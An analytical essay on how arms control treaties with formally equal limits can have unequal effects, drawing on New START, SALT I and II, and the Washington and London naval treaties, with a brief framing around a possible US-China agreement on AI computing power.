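# Treaty designs that make unequal limits look equal

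## How a treaty can be equal on paper and unequal in effect

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which states limit the weapons they build, keep or deploy. The states that sign one rarely start from equal positions. One may have more missiles, better missiles, or allies closer to the likely fighting, so a limit that suits it may put its rival at a disadvantage. Governments have still signed many limits that left them worse off than a rival. They seem to have found this easier when the text set the same number or rule for both sides, and the disadvantage came from what each side already had and the situation it faced. Negotiators would face the same difficulty in any agreement between the United States and China on computing power for artificial intelligence, because the two countries also start with unequal amounts of it.

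A treaty is formally equal when its text gives every party the same rights and the same numbers. *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System* (Viola, Snidal and Zürn, 2015) distinguishes this from several other properties that are often confused with it. States differ in resources (territory, money, arms and expertise) but are alike in function, since each is sovereign and none takes orders from another. They may have equal standing before the law without having an equal say in making it. The paper points out that even with this legal equality, a law applied equally to all can discriminate in its effects. A common limit on missiles can have unequal effects in this way.

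### The permitted ratio, the held ratio and the cuts

Arguments about whether a treaty is fair usually mix up three quantities: the ratio between what the treaty allows each party to hold (the permitted ratio), the ratio between what the parties actually hold (the held ratio), and the cuts each party must make to comply. Equal limits in the text fix only the permitted ratio, at one to one.

Suppose State A holds 100 launchers (the silos, tubes and vehicles from which missiles are fired) and State B holds 60, a ratio of 5 to 3. They agree on an equal ceiling, L, which is the same maximum for both parties regardless of what each holds at signature. A party that holds H launchers must destroy H − L of them if H is above L. If H is below L, it destroys nothing and may add up to L − H launchers.

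| Equal ceiling | Permitted ratio | A's cut | B's cut | Held ratio after the cuts | B's unused allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1:1 | 0 | 0 | 100:60 | 40 |
| 80 | 1:1 | 20 | 0 | 80:60 | 20 |
| 60 | 1:1 | 40 | 0 | 60:60 | 0 |

Suppose A has 100 launchers, B has 60, and a treaty limits each to 100. A can keep all its launchers but can't add any, while B can add 40 if it has the money and factories to build them. The equal limit leaves A's lead intact if B can't build more, but lets B catch up if it can.

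With a ceiling of 80, A scraps a fifth of its launchers and B scraps none. A still has a third more launchers than B, but B may build 20 to draw level, under a treaty that was probably advertised as a reduction. With a ceiling of 60, A loses 40 percent of its launchers and its whole lead. B would have to make cuts only if the ceiling were below 60. The permitted ratio is the same in all three treaties, so most of the real bargaining is over the ceiling, L.

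A diplomat could also defend a treaty as equal if, instead of setting the same ceiling for both sides, it required the same number of cuts, the same percentage cut, or a freeze on building. Suppose A has 100 launchers and B has 60. If each side scraps 20 launchers, A keeps 80 and B keeps 40, so A's lead grows from 5:3 to 2:1. If each side scraps 20 percent, they keep 80 and 48, and the ratio stays the same. If each side only promises to stop building, they keep 100 and 60.

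New START, the nuclear treaty that Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010, closely resembles the invented case. Collina reports in *It's Official* that on 5 February 2011, the day the treaty took effect, the United States had 882 deployed delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and Russia had 521, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. The treaty limited each country to 700, so the United States had to take 182 vehicles out of deployment, while Russia could have added 179.

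The treaty's other two ceilings had different effects on the same two countries. Deployed warheads were limited to 1,550. The United States had 1,800 and Russia had 1,537, so the United States had to cut 250 while Russia could add 13. The treaty also limited launchers, deployed or not, to 800. *Some New START data released* (2011) gives totals of 1,124 for the United States and 865 for Russia, so both had to cut, the United States by 324 and Russia by 65.

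According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the presidents' joint understanding of July 2009 placed the limit on delivery vehicles somewhere between 500 and 1,100. Any limit in that range would have been formally equal. Compared with deployed holdings in 2011, a limit of 1,100 would have required no cuts from either side, but a limit of 500 would have required the United States to cut 382 vehicles and Russia 21. The comparison is rough because the negotiators had not yet added the separate limit on non-deployed launchers.

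The United States may have done less badly out of this than the cuts suggest. Collina, writing for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, notes that Moscow was already retiring old missiles during the talks, whereas the American systems would serve for decades. He also argues that the treaty gave Russia the confidence to keep reducing its forces. That may be right, but the counts do not establish it, and he concedes that Russia remained free to build back up to the limits.

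### Where an inequality can sit unseen

Unused allowance is one source of inequality under equal limits, but the choice of what to count is perhaps the largest. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* breaks down the American total of 882 missiles and bombers: 450 were land-based intercontinental missiles and 288 were submarine missiles, which leaves 144 bombers. Each counted as one toward the ceiling of 700. Yet a bomber needs hours to reach its target and a missile needs about half an hour, and they carry different loads. A state whose strength lies in a type of weapon that the treaty undercounts, or does not count, can keep that strength while using less of its allowance.

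The baseline date matters most in a freeze, because a freeze favours whichever side built more before that date. SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, opened in November 1969 and produced an Interim Agreement in May 1972. The agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles at 1972 levels for five years, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Supporters compared the agreed levels with those they expected after five years without any agreement, and found the agreement better. In a critique reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the critic objected that this comparison deliberately skipped over the levels at the start of the talks. The two sides could have reached opposite conclusions even if both had their figures right, because they used different baselines.

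The same critique objects that the Soviet Union kept a higher total throw weight, the payload that its missiles could lift, as well as more launchers. Throw weight is an inequality of quality, since one missile may carry several times the payload of another even though each counts as one launcher. The launcher total also doesn't show which weapons are newer or more accurate.

Geography can make a rule unequal even when the rule classifies weapons correctly. Atomic Archive notes that the United States had distant allies to defend, while the Soviet Union's were nearby. A medium-range American bomber based in Europe could reach Soviet territory, but a Soviet bomber of the same range based at home could not reach the United States. A rule that covered only intercontinental weapons would therefore leave out American aircraft that mattered a good deal to Moscow, while a rule that covered every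 weapon able to hit the other side's homeland would include those aircraft but not their Soviet counterparts.

Finally, a limit may start earlier for one party than for another, or it may end. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted restrictions that other states did not have. But the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* quotes a paragraph under which Iran's programme was eventually to be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

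### Five designs

Negotiators have put these hiding places to use in five main ways.

- An equal ceiling with freedom to mix sets one total for each party, which the party may fill with any combination of the counted types.
- An offset is a concession in one area that compensates a party for an inferior limit in another, as when a state accepts fewer warships in return for a ban on its rivals' nearby bases.
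- A disarmament pledge is a promise by the better-armed parties to give up their advantage at some later time, in exchange for restraint by the others now.
- End dates and reviews make an inferior position look temporary: a sunset clause ends a restriction on a fixed date, and a review clause obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the treaty at set times.
- A universal rule binds every state in identical words but has a differential effect, an unequal burden on parties in different positions; a ban on nuclear tests costs least to a state that has already done its testing.

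One treaty can combine several of these designs, and states also swap one for another. Fehl's *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* (2013) follows arms control institutions from 1945 onward and finds that particular forms of inequality disappear, while new forms replace or supplement older ones. Fehl calls this mutation, and she finds no recent trend toward deeper inequality.

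### Why leaders pay for form

A government usually has to win approval for a treaty at home, where opponents can attack it simply by citing two unequal limits. SALT I set such limits. When the U.S. Congress approved the Interim Agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972), it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, who thought the terms too generous to Moscow. The amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to limits inferior to the Soviet ones. Jackson's test applied only to the permitted ratio, the ratio between the two sides' limits, so a later treaty could pass it with almost any held ratio, the ratio between the forces they actually had.

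Foreign audiences matter too, sometimes even when little tangible is at stake. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, describe how Japan, by then a major power, asked the 1919 Paris peace conference for a clause on racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. The American drafter David Hunter Miller remarked that one version had no particular legal effect and that nobody had intended it to have any. He thought a version with a real effect would be impossible. At the final meeting the Japanese delegates asked only for a line in the preamble endorsing the equality of nations, but even that failed because support was not unanimous. Japan had used diplomatic influence to seek wording that would have changed hardly anyone's obligations, and other governments still thought it worth refusing.

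Leaders also worry about precedent, because the limits in one agreement tend to become the starting point for negotiating the next. Article VII of the SALT I Interim Agreement, in the text that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, provides that its obligations "shall not prejudice the scope or terms" of later limits. Similarly, under paragraph xi of the Iran deal, in the copy from the Office of Senator Durbin, the measures should not count as precedents for any other state. Such a disclaimer is easy to write but may not work. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a critic of the deal, read the paragraph as a tacit admission that Iran had won permission to enrich uranium. It predicted that countries which had held back, such as the United Arab Emirates, would now have reason to demand the same.

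Any government can appeal to Article 2(1) of the Charter of the United Nations, which founds the organization on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". In 1970 the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* added that states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences. But the Charter also names five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 27 gives every Council member one vote, but requires nine votes for any non-procedural decision, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five can therefore veto such a decision alone, although the article does not use the word "veto".

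The smaller states knew they were agreeing to an unequal arrangement. Koskenniemi and Kari quote a Dutch submission of January 1945, which protested that the draft plan invited the smaller powers to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". The Dutch and the other smaller states reluctantly accepted the veto because the great powers would not have joined without it. The Soviet jurist Eugene Korovin argued in 1946 that the great powers' privileges served all states because they matched those powers' greater obligations.

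Formal equality is unlikely to work by deceiving governments, since their staffs can do the sums in the table above in a minute. There is some statistical evidence that weaker states do these calculations. In an article summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse argues that rivalry with a major power lowers a smaller state's support for arms control, because major powers can shape the terms so that the heavier limits fall on their rivals.

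Even if governments can see that the limits are unequal in effect, equal wording may satisfy legislators and voters at home, allies and other onlookers, or the officials who will have to negotiate the next treaty. It may also satisfy the weaker government itself, if that government values a right to build that it cannot yet afford to use. Or the wording may have satisfied nobody in particular, because the weaker side signed only to avoid a worse outcome and nobody had to give up anything for the equal wording. To distinguish these explanations, we can look at negotiations in which a government made a real concession to get the wording, or walked away over the wording when the substance was acceptable.

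## Naval limits, 1922 to 1936: an open ratio softened by side terms

Japan accepted smaller naval limits than the United States and Britain in 1922 and again in 1930. In January 1936 it walked out of a later conference because the other powers would not agree to an equal limit. By then its diplomats were saying that Japan would not build up to an equal limit even if it got one, which comes close to arguing over wording alone. But some of what Japan asked for would also have changed the balance of ships.

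### Tonnages without a ratio

The Washington Conference ran from November 1921 to February 1922. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed its naval treaty, which mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and other big-gun warships. Article IV, as reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and Britain, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy.

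Historians usually call this the 5:5:3 ratio, but none of the treaty's articles states a ratio. The reader has to divide Japan's 315,000 tons by the American 525,000, which gives 60 percent. The aircraft carrier limits, 135,000 tons for the Americans and 81,000 for the Japanese, also give 60 percent. Leaving the ratio out hid very little, since the unequal numbers appear in a single sentence, but it did leave room for error. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15:15:10, which would have allowed Japan 350,000 tons.

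Article IV is also a limited guide to the fleets of the time, because it capped only replacement tonnage, and the treaty barred nearly all replacement for ten years. In the meantime, each navy could keep the ships the treaty listed by name. The American list had 18 ships totaling 500,650 tons, the British list 22 ships totaling 580,450 tons, and the Japanese list 10 ships totaling 301,320 tons. Japan therefore held 60 percent of the American tonnage but only 52 percent of the British.

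The London Treaty of 1930 then postponed replacement until after 1936, the year Japan's withdrawal ended the Washington Treaty. Apart from two new British ships, the three largest navies never laid down a battleship under the Article IV limits. They reached 5:5:3 in actual ships by scrapping. The London Treaty removed three American, five British and one Japanese capital ship from fighting service. After some earlier exchanges, this left the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with 9.

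### What Japan got in return

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, had a reason to accept the lower figure even without compensation. According to the National WWII Museum, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat to Japan. A fixed 60 percent was worth accepting if the United States could otherwise have built enough ships to push Japan below that ratio.

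Japan also bargained to keep the *Mutsu*, a 33,800-ton battleship heavier than any on the American list. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, all three navies agreed to scrap more old ships in an exchange that let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States finish two battleships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain build two new ones. The treaty contains each of these permissions, but no article connects them.

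The exchange looks like a poor bargain for Japan if we count only the newest battleships, with 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. Without it, Japan would have had one, the United States one and Britain none; with it, Japan had two, the United States three and Britain, eventually, two. Japan gave up parity with the United States in the best class of ship to keep the *Mutsu*. Perhaps its leaders thought scrapping the ship would be humiliating, or perhaps they valued a second modern ship more than they minded the Americans having a third.

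The larger concession concerned bases. Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in certain parts of the Pacific as they stood on the day of signing. They could not build new bases there, add repair facilities or strengthen coast defences, but they could replace worn-out equipment.

For the United States the freeze covered its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii or the islands near the American mainland, most of Alaska and the Panama Canal. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and British islands east of the 110th meridian, except those close to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could fortify it. For Japan it covered Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups, but not the home islands.

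All three parties therefore made concessions in nearly the same words, but Japan kept every dockyard it would need for a war in its own waters, while the United States lost the right to build one there.

### Why 60 percent went further near Japan

A fleet needs fuel, ammunition and docks, and it loses strength as it moves away from them. A damaged Japanese battleship off Formosa could reach a home dockyard in a few days, but a damaged American one near Manila would have had to return to Hawaii, about 5,000 miles away, because Article XIX prohibited enlarging the yards nearer the fighting. The United States also had an Atlantic coast to guard, and Britain had to keep ships at home and in the Mediterranean.

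If the United States could keep only three-fifths of its permitted 525,000 tons in the western Pacific, it would have 315,000 tons there, exactly the Japanese limit. If it could keep only half, Japan would have a fifth more tonnage there than the Americans. Off California, Japan would have had the same disadvantage, because its ships would have been the ones far from a dock. This calculation is crude, since it ignores gunnery, aircraft and the age of the ships, but it shows how the freeze on bases made up for Japan's lower limit by preserving the distance between American docks and the western Pacific.

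Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, concludes that Article XIX was meant to make the western Pacific a zone of peace but also made Japan the dominant military power there and left Hong Kong exposed. The United States gave up the right to build a major base at Guam or Manila, but how much it lost is harder to judge, because Congress might never have funded one.

### London, 1930: one category, two ratios

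Washington had set no totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to Pen & Sword's summary of its book *Warships After London*, France and Japan used this freedom during the 1920s to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Britain and the United States responded by trying to extend the 1922 ratios to the smaller classes. The 1927 Geneva conference failed to do so, although *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of that conference, credits it with preparing the way for the London agreement three years later.

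Time reported that Japan's chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijirō, had gone to London to win a total of 70 percent. Article 16 of the treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets the following limits in tons. The treaty does not include the totals or the percentages.

| Category | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
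|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan's total across the four categories was 69.75 percent of the American total, just short of the 70 percent Wakatsuki wanted. For heavy cruisers, the strongest ships in the table, Japan's limit was only 60 percent of the American one.

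The Reed-Matsudaira compromise covered heavy cruisers. It was named after David Reed, an American senator in the delegation, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London. The United States kept the right to 18 heavy cruisers but promised in Article 18 to delay completing the last three. It planned to complete 15 ships, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938.

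Japan's 108,400 tons came to 72 percent of the tonnage of 15 American ships of 10,000 tons each. If each further American ship was the same size, the share would fall to 68 percent with the sixteenth, 64 percent with the seventeenth and 60 percent with the eighteenth. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, before the last two ships could be completed, so the ratio of completed ships could not fall to the table's 60 percent while the treaty was in force.

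The delay also made one of the treaty's limits unreachable by its stated date. Article 16 sets the American maximum for completed heavy cruisers on 31 December 1936 at 180,000 tons, but under Article 18 the United States could have had only about 160,000 tons by then. The London table therefore showed Japan further behind in heavy cruisers than it would actually be, whereas New START's common limit of 700 concealed a real American lead. An American senator could defend the treaty by citing the 60 percent figure, while a Japanese minister could cite 72 percent.

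Both governments gave up some planned ships. A. V. Alexander, Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons that the Americans had come to London with a programme of 23 heavy cruisers, according to a wire report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan would stay at the 12 it had and drop its plans to build more. So Japan scrapped no heavy cruisers, and the compromise gave it a few years in which its rival could not pull further ahead.

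Another clause of Article 18 gave the United States a limited freedom to mix cruiser types by letting it replace any of the three late heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. The figure was set so that exchanging all three would bring the American cruiser total to 338,998 tons, two tons short of the British total of 339,000. The full exchange would have left Japan with 72 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers but cut its share in light cruisers from 70 percent to 53.

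The three governments allowed few other transfers between categories of ship. They could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, but only up to 10 percent of the category that received it. A month after signing, the American ambassador in Tokyo asked Japan to confirm that a navy could replace an ageing light cruiser only with another light cruiser. Japan agreed within three days. Otherwise, Japan might have replaced old light cruisers with new heavy ones.

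Submarines were the only category in which Japan had full parity. They suited a navy that expected to wait for an enemy near home, and they were one of the classes Japan had built in the 1920s to offset its battleship limit. The equal limit may therefore have hurt Japan more than it helped, because it restricted one of the ways Japan could make up for having fewer battleships.

Article 23 provided that the parties would meet again in 1935 and that nothing in the treaty would "prejudice the attitude" of any of them there. Japan could therefore accept 60 percent for heavy cruisers without conceding that 60 percent was right. But the other powers were just as free to defend the old ratios, and they did. SALT I later included a disclaimer similar to Article 23.

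The American Senate approved the treaty on the understanding that no secret letters or agreements modified it. Any further terms to soften the ratio for Japan would therefore have had to appear in the text or in published notes, where the treaty's opponents in Tokyo, including much of the naval leadership, could judge them.

### The equal ceiling that Japan asked for

In September 1934 the American naval attaché in Tokyo warned Washington that Japan would demand equality and denounce the Washington Treaty before the end of the year, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. When the delegations met in London on 24 October, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", a single total tonnage that each navy could build up to but not exceed. This equal ceiling is the most obviously fair of all the designs, but the two larger naval powers saw it as a demand for superiority.

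Their reasoning follows from the distances in the Pacific. The table compares the 15 American battleships left after the London Treaty with Japan's actual nine, and then with the 15 Japan would have had under equal limits.

| American battleships that can operate near Japan | Japan's strength with 9 ships | Japan's strength with 15 ships |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (all) | 60% | 100% |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 75% | 125% |
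| 9 (three-fifths) | 100% | 167% |

With nine ships Japan could hope for an even fight in its own waters, but with 15 it would outnumber the Americans there unless they brought every battleship they had. According to an American statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reproduced by ibiblio, changing the old 5-5-3 ratio to either 5-5-5 or 3-3-3 would make Japan superior. If each country were allowed 15 ships, Japan could build six more and nobody would scrap any. If the limit were nine each, the United States and Britain would have to scrap six apiece, while Japan would scrap none.

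When Ambassador Saitō Hiroshi announced the end of the Washington Treaty in December 1934, he said that Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common limit, according to *FULL SECURITY*, a report in Papers Past. Under a limit of five battleships, for example, Japan would have scrapped four of its nine, close to Saitō's half, and the United States and Britain would have scrapped ten each. This would have been a real sacrifice for Japan, but it would have made its navy equal to two others that also had other oceans to defend.

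In a statement reproduced by ibiblio, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied that the main question in the talks had been whether disarmament could rest on "equality of armament" or on "equality of security". By equality of security he meant that each navy should be able to defend its own waters, which on this view required unequal fleets. The argument has force, though it came from the side with the larger limit, and Japan could answer that American security seemed to require a fleet able to cross the Pacific. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, offered cuts for every navy that would keep their relative strengths, as Time's *international words of warning* reported, and so would have left Japan at 60 percent.

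### The British alternative

Britain tried to find wording that would satisfy Japan without giving it more ships. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Davis on 6 November 1934 that he would ask the Japanese about a two-part treaty, which he called a face-saving formula. The preamble would recognise "the inherent equality of sovereign rights", and the body would fix a maximum building programme for each navy at existing levels. Hull summarised the attempt in a telegram to Tokyo (Office of the Historian, *500.A15A5/284b*).

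Matsudaira gave Japan's answer later that month. Simon relayed it to the Americans, whose secretary recorded it in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), so this account passed through two other people. Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance" and still wanted the common upper limit. But Matsudaira believed that Japan would never build up to the limit once it had such an arrangement, and that agreement on the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference at home.

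Matsudaira doubted that his government could accept building programmes as contractual obligations, because the treaty would then have declared equality in its preamble while binding Japan to a lower number. The minutes also mention a looser variant, in which each government would declare its programme without promising it to the others. Matsudaira had not said whether Japan could accept that. Under this variant, the old proportions would have lasted for as long as each government chose to keep them, and no treaty would have obliged Japan to keep a smaller fleet.

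The British formula and Japan's common upper limit would have led to much the same fleets if both sides meant what they said. Britain proposed equal wording but unequal binding programmes, while Japan proposed an equal binding limit and gave an assurance that it would not use all of it. The Japanese plan put the United States at risk if that assurance failed. A later government in Tokyo could have built up to parity without breaking any rule, because the assurance was only an ambassador's statement of what he expected.

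Some evidence suggests that the assurance was sincere, at least for the moment. *List of Papers*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that in September the American embassy read a letter from Yoshida, a former vice foreign minister, as a hint that money might be the controlling factor in Japanese policy. *NAVAL POLICY*, in Papers Past, reports that in January 1936 a Japanese spokesman repeated that Japan did not mean "to build up level with Britain and the United States". A government short of money could sincerely promise not to build, but the other powers had to consider what it would do with the same right once it had more money.

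Japan also wanted to keep the freeze on Pacific fortifications, which had offset its acceptance of a 60 percent limit in 1922. When Simon asked about the freeze, Matsudaira answered unofficially that he was quite certain Japan would favour continuing it. Parity with the freeze still in place would have left the Americans with the worst figures in the table and no legal way to improve them by building a base closer to Japan.

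### Why the wording failed too

Washington refused the British preamble, even though it would have changed no ship totals, because negotiating would itself be a concession. In the Office of the Historian's *500.A15A5/280a*, a telegram of 22 November, Hull argued that starting new talks at once would grant Japan's main demand, an end to the existing ratios, before Japan had conceded anything. He also feared it would set a bad precedent. The next day, Davis told the British that the essential thing was to let the Japanese go home with nothing in their pockets.

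The British thought this a mistake. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald believed the Japanese did not need concessions and wanted only to show that their chief naval delegate, Yamamoto, had stood his ground to the end. Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office wanted to avoid any appearance of a common front, so that moderates in Tokyo could argue that Japan still had something to gain from an agreement. But Washington expected that even an insignificant gain would let the militarists claim a diplomatic victory.

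Both governments therefore believed that form mattered in Japanese politics, but they disagreed about whom it would help. Neither theory was tested, because Japan had already turned down the formula and the Americans never supported it. Davis found it hard to see why a smaller navy should hurt Japan's prestige, and pointed out that the American army was smaller than the Japanese one.

Japan gave formal notice at the end of December 1934. The treaty required two years' warning, so its limits would end on 31 December 1936. The powers met again in London in December 1935, where Admiral Nagano Osami explained the common upper limit once more. The Office of the Historian's *500.A15A5/618* records that the American delegation told him his explanation had, if anything, strengthened its conviction that the principle would not work. Papers Past's *IMPASSE REACHED* reports that on 15 January 1936 the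 other delegations stated their objections in turn and Japan withdrew.

Japan walked out partly over the wording, if we believe that it had no intention of building to an equal limit. But it refused Britain's offer of equal wording with binding unequal programmes, so it also wanted at least the legal freedom to build. In 1930, Japan had accepted an openly unequal limit on heavy cruisers in exchange for a delay that changed the actual number of ships. Both episodes suggest that Japan valued real freedom to build more than a declaration of equality.

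The United States, Britain and France signed a formally equal treaty in March 1936, but Italy, the fourth power that had stayed in London, did not. The treaty limited any capital ship to 35,000 tons and, subject to certain conditions, 14-inch guns, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand. It did not continue the limits on total tonnage, so each party could build as many such ships as it could afford. The freeze on bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong ended with the Washington Treaty that December.

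## Equal totals with freedom to mix: SALT and New START

In 1934 the United States refused Japan an equal naval ceiling because it would have let Japan's smaller navy catch up. In the 1970s American negotiators asked the Soviet Union for an equal ceiling, after Congress had objected to the unequal limits in their existing agreement. Many officials thought that the forces this agreement left uncounted made up for the difference.

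### The unequal limits of 1972

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers on land and on submarines. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union had 1,618. The agreement's protocol, reproduced by the National Academies, allowed the United States 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union 950.

Adding these figures overstates the Soviet limit. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the Soviet Union could go above 740 submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers in exchange. Its practical total was therefore about 2,358, while the United States had 1,710, a ratio of nearly 1.4 to 1.

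This exchange rule allowed freedom to mix in only one direction, since new submarine missiles could replace old land missiles but not the reverse. The Soviet Union used it fully. By November 1978 it had 210 more submarine launchers and 220 fewer land launchers than the 1972 baseline, according to data in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

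Washington accepted fewer launchers because it led in areas the agreement did not limit. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's own history, lists American leads in warheads, accuracy and MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile strike several targets. The agreement also left out bombers, of which the United States had more than three times as many as the Soviet Union. Forward-based systems, such as American aircraft stationed within reach of Soviet territory, were excluded too, although Moscow had wanted to include them.

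Nothing in the agreement stopped the Soviet Union from acquiring the American advantages that the limits did not count. It first successfully tested a MIRVed missile in August 1973, and by November 1978 it had 704 launchers for such missiles, against 1,046 American ones. The American lead in technology shrank while the agreement preserved the Soviet lead in launchers.

### Jackson's test and the equal total

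Senator Jackson's amendment asked that a later treaty not hold the United States to inferior limits. It was only a request, but a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and administration officials regarded Jackson as the key figure there. President Nixon let him choose General Edward Rowny to represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

American officials had settled on equal totals with freedom to mix before SALT II, the second round of talks, opened in November 1972. The totals would cover bombers as well as missiles, and including bombers removed most of the inequality. According to 1978 figures, the Soviet Union had 638 more missile launchers than the United States, but only 220 more launchers and bombers combined.

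The panel that prepared the American position, chaired by Henry Kissinger, considered three possible ceilings. The United States then had about 2,200 launchers and the Soviet Union about 2,500. A ceiling of 2,500 would have required no cuts and let the United States add 300. A ceiling of 2,200 would have required the Soviet Union to cut 300 and the United States to cut none. At 1,500, the Soviet Union would have had to cut 1,000 and the United States 700. Kissinger thought 2,500 would be the easiest to negotiate, but he doubted that Congress would pay for the extra American launchers.

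Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted equal totals even though Congress might never fund the forces to reach them. In May 1973 he wrote that equal totals, "even at the 2500 level", were much more important than an agreement that favoured the Soviet Union in launchers.

Officials also disagreed about how much freedom to mix the United States should ask for. The instructions of May 1973 proposed a total of 2,350 and would have let each side replace land missiles with submarine missiles or bombers, but not the reverse. This suited the United States, which expected to move missiles to sea, where they were harder to destroy. The Pentagon wanted the right to swap in both directions and an equal right to the heavy missiles that only the Soviet Union had.

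### Vladivostok, 1974

In October 1974 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, offered Kissinger limits of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. In 1972 the Soviet Union had similarly claimed a right to add submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the United States had rejected the claim.

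Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that he saw no military problem with the offer. The United States planned a force of 1,976, so even 2,200 was more than it needed, and he didn't think 200 extra Soviet launchers would give Moscow a meaningful advantage. But he expected a bad political reaction to the disparity and advised Ford to press for equal numbers. This is unusually direct evidence that a government wanted equal wording for domestic reasons.

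Brezhnev was willing to give the United States the right to have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles in 1985 if the Americans agreed not to use that right. Japan's diplomats had suggested much the same arrangement in 1934, except that Japan was seeking the equal right for itself and volunteered not to use it.

Under Kissinger's counterproposal, the United States would stay at 2,200 launchers and bombers through 1983 if the Soviet Union stayed at 1,120 MIRVed missiles for the same period. In 1984 and 1985 each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, including 1,320 MIRVed missiles. The United States would thus hold off on its last 200 launchers and bombers if the Soviet Union did the same with its last 200 MIRVed missiles.

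Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November and agreed on equal limits without the delays. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, and up to 1,320 of its missiles could have MIRVs, in whatever mix it chose. The limits were to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985.

Brezhnev gave up the extra 200 launchers and his claim to compensation for allied missiles and forward-based systems. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that he would rather have extended the 1972 agreement. The two sides had agreed to leave the forward-based systems aside.

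In June, Nixon had proposed limiting the United States to 1,100 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union to 700. Ford gave up on a lower Soviet limit and also accepted an agreement that did not limit throw weight (missile payload).

Dropping Kissinger's delay to get equal wording left the Soviet Union free to exceed 1,120 MIRVed missiles before 1984. This was a real concession if the Soviet Union would have done so. But it had only 752 by June 1979, so the United States may have given up very little. The United States also had no plans to build the extra launchers it won in exchange.

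The accord did not count British, French or Chinese weapons, or the forward-based systems. At a National Security Council meeting in December, Kissinger pointed out that the forward-based aircraft could do the Soviet Union a lot of damage in a first strike. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, interrupted: "I hope you will not use that argument publicly." The argument might have reassured senators that the totals were fair to the United States, but it would have supported Moscow's case for compensation.

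Negotiators postponed the questions of cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, then spent much of the next five years on them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, complained in 1975 that Moscow could not accept 11,000 "free warheads" on American air-launched cruise missiles, which did not count toward the total.

### SALT II: equal limits and unequal cuts

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the total of 2,400 until 1981, when the limit would fall to 2,250. Each party could decide the composition of its total within three sublimits, which are lower maximums for particular types. The two governments also declared what they held on the day of signing.

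| What the treaty counted | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |

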